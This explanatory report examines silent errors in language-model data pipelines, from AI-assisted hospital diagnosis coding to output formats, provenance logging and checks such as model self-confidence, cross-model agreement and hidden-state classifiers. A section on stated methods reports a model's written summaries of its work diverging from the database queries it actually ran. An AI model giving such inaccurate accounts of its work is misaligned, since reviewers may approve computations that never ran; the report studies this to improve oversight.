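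A single wrong diagnosis code can change how much an insurer pays a hospital. American insurers commonly pay a price per admission that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can move the patient into a more expensive group.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, estimated that hospitals' use of AI in coding had helped add $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association says the analysis builds on its earlier research, so the method is probably similar to that of *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin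 and colleagues, 2026), a March study by the association's data partner.

That study classed each admission as complex or not by its DRG. It then compared actual spending in 2024–25 with what spending would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, a complex one costs $5,000 more than a simple one, and the complex share rises from 47% to 60%. The method would attribute $650,000 of extra spending to coding (130 × $5,000), even if 130 more patients had really been sicker.

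The researchers therefore looked for signs that care had not changed. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in under three years, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. They then examined anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, and the table compares hospitals where coding of this condition grew by more than 30% with the rest.

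| Share of maternity admissions | Fast-growth hospitals, 2022 | Fast-growth hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coded with anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Received a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The insurers argue that transfusions should have risen with the diagnoses. But even in the other hospitals, transfusions were only about an eighth as common as anaemia codes, so it is normal for a patient coded with anaemia not to have a transfusion. The fast-growth hospitals also started with half the others' rate of anaemia coding, so they may have been missing cases. Catching up would explain a rise to about 8%, but not to 12.3% unless the other hospitals are still missing cases too.

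Hospitals and the companies that sell coding software say the tools find real conditions. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, called earlier claims unsubstantiated and cited an ageing population. Ageing is a weak explanation for a sudden rise at a tenth of hospitals, and weaker still for maternity patients. The software companies argue more convincingly that their tools correct years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, told reporters that some of the increase might be correct coding but that unjustified coding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

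Claims data cannot show whether added diagnosis codes are correct. Anaemia codes increase whether a hospital starts coding real cases it used to leave out or starts coding anaemia in patients who don't have it. Telling these apart requires evidence from the patient's chart, such as blood test results and the doctor's notes. Claims also don't record whether software proposed a code, so the link to AI rests largely on timing.

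One insurer reviewed charts at a hospital system where anaemia codes had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. That is strong evidence of wrong codes at that system, but the insurer picked an extreme case and used its own obstetrician, so the figure can't be applied to other hospitals. The hospitals could also have been finding missed diagnoses at the same time as they added false ones. If nearly 20% of the coded patients did meet the criteria, that would be more than 4% of admissions, which is above the 2.9% that the system coded in 2022.

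Some correct codes are still hard to justify as a reason for higher payment. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some make no difference to the patient's care. Checking such a code against the chart would find no error, and whether the code should raise the bill is a question about the payment rules.

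### How much error is tolerable

The acceptable error rate depends on the decision, how rare the condition is, and whether errors affect some kinds of records more than others. If a flag only prompts a nurse to reread a chart, it may be acceptable for 35% of flags to be wrong if they catch most of the cases. If a flag triggers a treatment or a payment, even 5% may be too many.

Once a team has set a limit on the share of flags that may be wrong, it can calculate the highest false positive rate that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is one flag in ten and the sensitivity is 90%. For a condition that affects 20% of patients, the false positive rate can be as high as 2.5%. The maximum falls to 0.2% at a prevalence of 2%, and to 0.02%, or one in 5,000 patients without the condition, at a prevalence of 0.2%.

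Comparisons between groups need an error limit for each group. Suppose two hospitals have the same true rate of a condition and a model makes no false positives. If its sensitivity is 81% at both hospitals, it will undercount the cases but correctly show that the rates are equal. If a better model reaches 90% at one hospital and stays at 81% at the other, overall accuracy will rise, but the second hospital will wrongly appear to have a 10% lower rate.

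## Which pipeline designs make errors visible?

A pipeline makes errors visible when a wrong output is likely to fail a check, or when the source stays close enough to the result for someone to notice a mismatch. It prevents errors when it leaves the model fewer decisions to make. These aims can conflict. Suppose one pipeline codes 95% of records correctly and all its mistakes look valid, while another codes only 92% correctly but rejects three-quarters of its mistakes. Out of 10,000 records, the first produces 500 silent errors. The second produces 200 silent errors and 600 rejected records that someone has to deal with. The second pipeline's data are safer to use if the team can handle the rejects.

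### One pizza order in six formats

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a simple task in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*. They trained two small models to turn pizza orders in everyday English into data for an ordering system, using six formats that hold the same information. They define the silent error rate as the share of orders for which the system can read the output but it doesn't match what the customer asked for. The other possible outcomes are a correct output, an output the system can't read, and a refusal of a genuine order.

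The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 1,357 human-written orders. The examples show how each format encodes, or begins to encode, a pizza with pepperoni and extra cheese.

| Format | Example | Correct | Silent error | Unreadable | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets (the data set's own) | `(ORDER (PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 1 )` | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
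| JSON | `{"orders":[{"type":"p"` | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Shortened brackets | `(0 (P (N 1)` | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Tags | `pizza n=1 extra=cheese topp=pepperoni` | 85.9% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Symbols | `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Plain words | `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Using plain words instead of brackets cut the silent error rate from 10.3% to 4.5% on Qwen and from 17.9% to 10.0% on the smaller model, LFM2.5-350M. Most of the improvement on Qwen came from exposing mistakes, as the share of unreadable outputs rose by four points. The share of correct orders rose by less than two points, which the researchers treat as a tie.

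The symbol format's accuracy was six points lower than the bracket format's, but its silent error rate was also slightly lower. A team that chose between the two on accuracy alone would pick brackets and send out slightly more wrong pizzas.

Negation explains part of the difference. In plain words, "no onions" stays "no onions", but the other formats require the model to translate it into a symbol or a special construct. Qwen made silent negation errors in 2.0% of orders with brackets and 0.2% with plain words. That difference accounts for just under a third of the gap between the two formats, a smaller share than confusing one value with another. Negation accounts for nearly half the gap between plain words and JSON.

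### When every output is valid

If a program can read every output, it never rejects one, so every mistake gets through unless the model refuses to answer. A program could read nearly all of Qwen's JSON. Constrained decoding ensures that every finished output fits the required structure, because software blocks any token that would break that structure before the model can write it.

Forcing a model's output to fit a schema can correct real mistakes. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and with the constraint they wrote the correct numbers instead.

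But the constraint could not add what a model had left out. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model only ever requested the search. The schema required at least one action, so the output was valid. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It got full marks because the scoring only checked that the email had a body.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema on small models shifted errors into outputs that were valid but wrong. A pipeline can ask a model to try again when its output is malformed, but a format check won't trigger a retry for these errors.

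Large models also produce valid structures with wrong contents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference. Exact matching counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". A more lenient score that gives credit for shared words was 86.9%. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy can fall when a provider's structured-output mode is on.

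Even if a large model always writes valid JSON, its errors therefore stay silent unless some other check catches them. Plain words are less certain to help such a model, because it has probably been trained on far more JSON and may handle negation well in any format. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may shrink in larger models, and they tested only pizza orders.

### Limiting what the model decides

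A pipeline can treat a model's code as a suggestion that ordinary software has to confirm. *Synthetic Hospital*, which builds fictional patient records from medical exam questions, does this for diagnoses. A model called Kimi 2.5 names each diagnosis and suggests a code from ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. Software then works through these steps and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. Look up the suggested code in the official table and accept it if it is specific enough for billing (83.2% of 53,746 diagnoses).
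2. Find a code whose description is identical to the diagnosis name (0.2%).
3. Find the code with the most similar description and accept it if the similarity score is at least 0.70 (4.3%).
4. Keep the unconfirmed code but flag it (7.3%).
5. Leave the diagnosis uncoded (5.0%).

The flags and blanks direct a reviewer to 12.3% of the diagnoses. But the first step, like retrieval for SNOMED CT, stops invented codes but not real codes assigned to the wrong diagnosis. The software has both the diagnosis name and the code's official description but does not compare them at this step. Ahn and colleagues count a mismatch between name and code as a separate type of failure, and a pipeline could test for it during the same lookup.

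The third step can turn a visible error into a silent one by replacing an invalid code with a valid code for a similarly named disease. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" differ by one character, so their similarity is far above 0.70. The right description would normally score higher, so the risk is greatest when the table contains no close match for the model's wording.

For SNOMED CT, the project gives the model less influence. It discards any codes that the model suggests and searches by name instead.

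Many fields need no judgement at all, so ordinary code can copy them. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarises the logs of industrial shifts for the next crew and for compliance staff. The first version asked a model to write each summary as JSON. Every output was valid, but none contained all the required sections. The engineers then went through the output fields and found that more than half of them already had a value in the log. They rebuilt the system in four passes:

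1. Ordinary code copies the known fields, such as times, severity levels and entry numbers.
2. The model answers only the questions that need judgement, such as what kind of event an entry describes, and attaches each answer to an entry number.
3. Ordinary code builds each output record from the original log and adds the model's answers. If the model has also supplied a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
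4. The model links each conclusion in the summary to the entries that support it.

On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with every required section rose from 0% to 47%. It reached 73% and then 100% after the engineers handled cases where there was nothing to report. The score measures only completeness, and the software now writes some missing entries itself, so it doesn't show that the model classified events correctly. The copied fields are a stronger result because they match the source by design. In the urine glucose example, copying "urine" into its own column would let a later check compare it with the specimen in the LOINC code. The fourth pass is the least tested.

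Models also make mistakes when they are not given the meaning of a term in a particular database. A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions, such as which sales count as revenue. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the effect of such definitions with 99 questions about a fictional retailer. They work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. Three models wrote database queries, once with only the list of tables and columns and once also with a document of about 9,000 characters that defined the measures and explained oddities in the data.

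| Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

One of the oddities was a table that recorded the retailer's full stock every day. Without the document, models often added the daily figures together and got totals about 1,000 times too large. The definitions made more difference than the choice of model. However, the analyst who wrote them already knew the data set, so a document written by someone less familiar with it might help less.

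The document reduces errors without exposing the ones that remain, and nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

### Allowing "no suitable code"

A model that must always give a code will guess when nothing fits. Allowing it to answer "no suitable code" turns some of those guesses into visible gaps. Suppose a model codes 1,000 terms and gets 100 wrong. If it instead leaves 150 terms blank, including 60 it would have got wrong, the silent errors fall from 100 to 40, but the data also lose 90 correct codes. People must then code the 150 blank terms, or the data stay incomplete. The benefit depends on the model leaving the right terms blank, and its stated confidence may be a poor guide to which terms it would get wrong.

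The loss of coverage can be large. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) reports that a method using a similarity threshold covered as little as 57% of some ICD chapters. In *Synthetic Hospital*, the LOINC rules assigned codes to only 28.9% of lab findings, although most of the rest were descriptions that do not belong in LOINC.

Models can also refuse some kinds of valid input more often than others. Ahmed and colleagues trained their models to refuse anything that was not purely an order. The models refused at least 95.9% of such inputs, but they also refused between 2.1% and 10.1% of real orders, depending on the model and format. With plain words, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the others. A medical pipeline that left unfamiliar phrasing uncoded could lose more diagnoses at one hospital than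 at another, distorting comparisons between them.

Software can also enforce refusals. In an enforced semantic layer, the model can request only measures that the layer defines, and software writes the query. In *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)*, dbt Labs, which sells such a layer, reports that the layer scored 0% on questions that need links between tables that it cannot express. A model that writes its own queries can attempt those questions and may get some right. But this kind of score counts a refusal the same as a wrong number. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, a benchmark from the same company, emphasise that the two approaches fail differently. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's account of that benchmark, the enforced layer typically declines to answer, while free-form queries return wrong numbers presented as correct.

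A blank value is more useful when the pipeline records why it is blank. When Microsoft's system has nothing to report, it records what it examined, so a reader can tell an uneventful shift from a software fault. In an OMOP table, however, a zero can mean either that a term has no equivalent or that the search for one failed.

### What to store for a later check

Some errors will get past any design. The table lists what a pipeline needs to store so that people can trace these errors, using the urine glucose result as the example.

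| Item to store | Example | Use in a later check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source value and record number | "Glucose, urine", 250 mg/dL | Compare the code with the original |
| Text the model relied on | The word "urine" and its position | Check one phrase instead of a whole document |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact release and the seventh version of the prompt | Find every record that a faulty version produced |
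| Terminology version | LOINC 2.82 | Tell a wrong code from one that was retired later |
| Raw answer and later changes | The model gave 2350-7 and a rule changed it to 2345-7 | Identify the step that caused the error |

If a pipeline stores the text supporting each output as an exact quotation, software can check that the words occur in the source. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. If a model assigns a diabetes code to a patient because of the sentence "mother had diabetes", the quotation is genuine but the code is wrong.

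*Synthetic Hospital* logs the raw output of every model call under a fingerprint of the input, and it records the source and coding method for each concept. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, describes a record that links an output to the prompt and AI system that produced it. HL7's *AI Provenance* specifies that record, which holds details of the model, its input and its output. A record of the whole input may not be enough if the input is a ten-page note, because a reviewer would still have to find the relevant sentence.

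Dutta and Moharir warn that these logs can reveal sensitive details and need access controls and limits on how long an organisation keeps them.

### When the stated method differs from the computation

A model's account of its work is a poor substitute for the query or program that ran. Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 questions about databases in three ways. The model wrote the query directly, after writing a short summary of the intended steps, or after filling in a structured plan listing the tables, filters and calculations.

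When the model wrote a summary first, 83 of the queries ran, but the summary, query and answer were consistent in only 67 cases, so about a fifth of the queries that ran failed this consistency check. A reviewer who read only the summary could have approved a computation that was never run.

Dutta and Moharir also compared the queries behind correct answers with reference queries. These checks failed for 11 of 20 correct answers with direct queries, 13 of 22 with summaries and 11 of 24 with structured plans. A wrong query can produce the right answer by luck. For instance, if every customer in a test database is active, leaving out the filter for active customers does not change the answer until someone adds an inactive customer.

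These proportions are very uncertain. For direct queries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 77%. The checker also rejects some valid queries because it cannot confirm they are equivalent to the reference, so the true share of wrong queries is probably lower. The results do not show that structured plans lead to better queries. The main advantage of these plans is that software can compare them with the query item by item, which is much harder with a prose summary.

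### Ruling out errors by construction

A type system rejects programs that combine incompatible kinds of data, so it can prevent some mistakes before any data arrive. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) applies this idea to whole pipelines. Each table has a declared grain (what one row stands for), and each operation has rules about the grains it accepts and produces.

It aims to prevent mistakes such as the fan trap. Suppose one table lists revenue by customer, sales channel and day, and another lists units sold by customer, product and day. On one day, a customer spends $100 through one channel and $50 through another, and buys one unit each of three products. Joining the tables on customer and day pairs every channel with every product, which makes six rows. Revenue then adds up to $450 instead of $150, and units to six instead of three. If the test data have only one channel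 and one product per customer, the totals are right and the test passes.

The standard join in Karayannidis's system allows each row of the main table to match at most one row of the other table, so it rejects this combination using only the table definitions. The protection seems to depend on using that join, because the system also offers joins without the restriction, and the faulty query's final table has the expected grain of one row per customer and day.

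This kind of prevention does not require anyone to suspect the fault or have test data that trigger it. Karayannidis describes two errors that experienced engineers made with tables that keep old versions of records. Claude Opus 4.8 also made both errors when working from the same written specification. Karayannidis is still measuring how many faults the method prevents in practice.

A type system guarantees only what its specification states. A medical pipeline could give each kind of specimen its own type, so that software rejects a serum glucose code on a urine result. This would prevent that error as long as the source names the specimen and the pipeline reads it correctly. But if a model reads "pneumonia ruled out" and assigns a pneumonia code, the type system accepts the row because it has the same type as a row for a patient who has pneumonia.

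## Can language models find the errors?

Language models can find many silent semantic errors, but they tend to miss the ones they would make themselves. A model can detect that a pneumonia code contradicts the phrase "pneumonia ruled out", which a format check or a type system cannot do. How well a check works depends on what information it adds to the model's original answer.

### Asking the same model again

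The easiest check is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each value and have a person review those with low ratings. This misses errors in values the model rates highly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Some models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether findings were present or absent in clinical text, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average. But good calibration does not guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model codes 1,000 terms, gets 900 right and states 90% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated,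 but its scores don't show a reviewer which 100 to fix. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of extraction from cybersecurity reports, therefore measures calibration separately from ranking, which is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested confidence scores on business invoices, where GPT-4o got 26% of the fields wrong. It used AUC, the chance that a correct field scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.69 for the model's stated confidence and 0.71 for the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

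Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. This catches answers that vary by chance, but it gives high confidence to a misreading that the model repeats every time. With five samples per field, Kumar's AUC rose only to 0.74.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so answers with strong agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a better guide to accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, which was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when it strongly agreed with itself. These are old models and very hard questions,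 so the error rates don't carry over to routine coding, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate.

Sampling also can't reveal a fault in the input. If a pipeline passes on the word "Glucose" without the fluid, the model may choose the blood code every time. Similarly, Kumar points out that a model can confidently copy text that scanning software has misread.

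Kumar got much better results by adding evidence from outside the model. A classifier that combined 40 signals, including how legible the scan was and whether two differently organised readings of the page agreed, reached an AUC of 0.93. The signals from the text-recognition software alone reached 0.90. The classifier needed 1,072 fields with known answers for training, and the test had only 267.

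### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A second model adds more information than a second sample, provided that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

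Suppose two models code 10,000 records, with error rates of 10% and 5%, and give the same wrong code whenever both are wrong. A person reviews every disagreement.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreements to review | Wrong codes that both models give | Wrong share of agreed codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1,400 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 0.39 | 890 | 305 | 3.3% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 500 | 500 | 5.3% |

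The number of hidden errors rises tenfold across the rows, even though neither model's accuracy changes. The row with the most hidden errors also has the fewest disagreements and gives reviewers the least work, so it looks best to the team.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers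 controlled for company and architecture.

Some of this agreement may have other causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, so people answering independently would also agree more than chance predicts. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will appear to share a mistake when they are all correct. But the check will miss a shared error whatever caused it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for the difficulty of each question and still found strong correlation. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges:

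effective judges = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

The result for nine judges is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for panels whose errors stay positively correlated.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9%) were wrong. Nine equally accurate judges who erred independently would almost never all give the same wrong answer. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the answers counted as wrong are defensible readings. Majority voting helped little, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models did worse on questions about Colombian law than the best model alone (84.3% versus 90.5%).

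Agreement between models is more reliable on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer for none of 530 maths problems and 6 of 198 science questions. Four of those six were genuine errors, each caused by a convention or assumption that all the models had adopted. Coding medical records is probably more like the science questions than the maths, because it depends heavily on conventions. For example, "glucose" with no specimen given usually means a blood test, and several models could easily make that assumption about the same urine result.

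Choosing a checker from another company may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from a different family can be worse than one from the same family if it makes more mistakes, so a team should look at accuracy first.

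### Comparing the output with the source

Back-translation turns the output into plain language and compares the result with the source. If the output is a code, software can look up the official description without a model. The blood code 2345-7 becomes "glucose in serum or plasma", which differs from the source text, "glucose, urine". The translation must use only the output, since a model given the source may restore the word "urine" and hide the error.

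If a model does the translation from memory, it may make the same mistake in both directions. For example, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a tumour-size code for the blood measurement MCV. If it also translated that code back to "MCV", comparing the result with the original would not reveal the error.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave models pairs of opposite claims. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, software can detect the contradiction without knowing which claim is true. But this check misses the error if the model accepts only the false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that between 22% and 70% of the shared errors in written answers produced no such contradiction.

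Back-translation can also miss the context of a phrase. A diabetes code assigned because of "mother had diabetes" translates back to "diabetes", which appears in the note, so the error goes undetected. The method also raises false alarms about codes that are deliberately broad, such as "Peck by bird" for a goose bite.

A model that judges the output against the whole source can consider context and look for omissions, but it can still miss errors or make the same ones. GPT-5.4 rated many damaged documents too highly in DELEGATE-52, and GPT-4o accepted 98 pairs of medical terms that a physician rejected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and a decision model, another kind of automatic judge, graded text. The language models made nearly all of the errors that the decision model had made confidently, even when given instructions meant to guard against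 the decision model's suspected weaknesses.

Shared errors also bias any accuracy figure from a model judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking their correct answers wrong when it was mistaken. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure this bias for each pairing of judge and model.

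The amount of data given to a judge also affects how well it finds errors. Plazotta and Klettke (2026), in *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, planted errors in tables and asked ten models to find them. Some errors were obvious, such as "tree" in a list of car brands, and others were contradictions within a record, such as a phone prefix from the wrong country. The models found a smaller share of the errors in larger tables and in tables where errors were more common. A pipeline would therefore probably catch more errors by submitting a few records at a time, each with its source, although this costs more.

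### ReDD and the model's internal states

As a model writes, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. These can contain signs of an error even when the model's answer includes no warning of it. A small classifier can learn to recognise those signs from examples that people have checked.

Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, built a system called ReDD that uses this method. It turns documents into tables in order to answer a query, such as the average cost of treatment at each hospital. It checks the tables as follows:

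1. An open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracts each value while software saves its hidden states.
2. For each layer, a classifier trained on 50 checked entries estimates the probability that the value is wrong.
3. Another 150 randomly chosen, checked entries set the threshold. ReDD uses some of them to divide the possible patterns of classifier scores into groups. It uses the rest to rank the groups by how well they separate right values from wrong ones. It then keeps just enough of the best groups to include the true verdict ("right" or "wrong") for a chosen share of the entries, 85% by default.
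4. For a new value, ReDD tests which verdicts fit its scores. It accepts the value only if "right" fits and "wrong" does not. Otherwise, it flags the value for correction by a person or by stronger models.

The best version also accounts for disagreement between the layers. Chao and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling and stated confidence on five sets of documents. The table shows the share of cells that were wrong or missing after each method flagged suspect values for correction.

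| Documents | No check | Repeated sampling | Stated confidence | ReDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text written from Spider databases | 6.2% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Text written from Bird databases | 8.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Galois company and sports data | 7.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Filings for medical devices | 9.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Legal contracts | 18.7% | 17.9% | 13.7% | 2.1% |

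ReDD removed 82 to 89% of the errors, compared with 21 to 29% for stated confidence and 4 to 15% for sampling. It flagged no more correct cells than the other two methods. The final answers improved even more, since one wrong cell can make a total wrong. On the Spider data, the share of queries answered correctly rose from 12% to 99%.

The paper's main claim is that ReDD cuts errors from up to 30% to below 1%. However, the 30% is the share of rows containing mistakes in the hardest data, while the later results are shares of cells. With default settings, 1.0 to 2.1% of cells were still wrong. If each cell in a ten-cell row has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of rows contain an error.

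A stricter setting left only 0.2% of the Spider cells wrong but required review of 31% of the output, whereas reviewing 9.2% left 2.5% wrong. Real records may be harder than the Spider and Bird documents, which GPT-5 wrote from existing tables. ReDD also needs access to hidden states, so it can't check closed models available only as online services.

### What the guarantee covers

ReDD sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses checked examples to determine how cautious a system should be. For a new entry drawn from the same source as those examples, the default setting guarantees at least an 85% probability that the true verdict is among those ReDD considers possible.

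This probability is an average over all entries, both right and wrong. If 94% of the extracted values are right, a system that accepted everything would give the correct verdict for 94% of entries, which satisfies an 85% guarantee without catching any errors. ReDD did far better than that in the experiments, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee that it will catch 85% of the errors. A guarantee about errors would need calibration on wrong entries, and 150 random entries with a 6% error rate contain only about nine wrong ones.

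The average can also hide a group of records on which the method works badly. If coverage is 95% for 800 common notes and 45% for 200 unusual ones, overall coverage is still 85%.

The guarantee also assumes that the checked and new entries are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new form, a new hospital or an update to the model can break this assumption, and the output may not show it. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may fall after a severe shift in the data. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that calibration behaved differently on drug labels and radiology reports, which the researchers had not seen in their earlier work on health records. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector of shared errors on internal states. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar data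 but 0.64 to 0.66 on new data sets.

ReDD reduces this risk by using 200 newly checked entries for every query. That suits a fixed archive better than a hospital feed that changes from week to week. To save labour, a committee of stronger models can label the training entries; in the tests, this changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. But if a committee also labels the calibration entries, the guarantee covers agreement with the committee, and any mistake its members share with the extracting model counts as correct.

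### An audit of 1,047 medical calculations

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. For its reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts and ordinary code did the calculations, so those answers can contain silent errors. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to audit the 1,047 answers, or labels, in the test set. The model received each note, question and label, along with the facts and formula behind the label, and could search the web for scoring rules. It audited each label five times and flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as wrong in at least four runs.

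A physician picked seven of the flagged labels from their own specialty and agreed with the model on all seven. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with as few as about 60% of the flags being right.

In a second stage, the same model recalculated every score five times without seeing the original label. The runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label in 887 cases. In 286 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5% or the model concluded that the note did not support a calculation. Physicians worked out the answers for 50 of the 286, chosen from those with the largest disagreements. The new label matched the physician's answer in 37 of the 50 cases, and the original label matched in 10.

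Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. "At least" is not quite justified, because some of the flags must be false alarms. Errors among the other 761 labels would raise the true figure, but no physician checked any of them. The five runs had not agreed on an answer for 160 of those labels, which may be some of the hardest cases. For the other 601, the new and original labels matched, which is reassuring only if Gemini and GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes.

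If 80% of the 286 flags are right, they identify 229 errors. If 5% of the unflagged labels are also wrong, the total is 267 errors, or 26% of the test set. If 20% are wrong, the total is 381, or 36%. We can't tell from the physicians' reviews which case is right. The similar results of the two stages (26.6% and 27.3%) don't settle it either, since both stages used the same model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among five runs would not catch a scoring rule that the model consistently misinterprets.

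### Ranking records and counting errors

Model-based checks are useful for deciding which records people should review first. Suppose a checker flags 800 of 10,000 records and half of the flags are right. Reviewers who read the flagged records would find 400 errors. If 5% of all records are wrong, reading 800 at random would find about 40.

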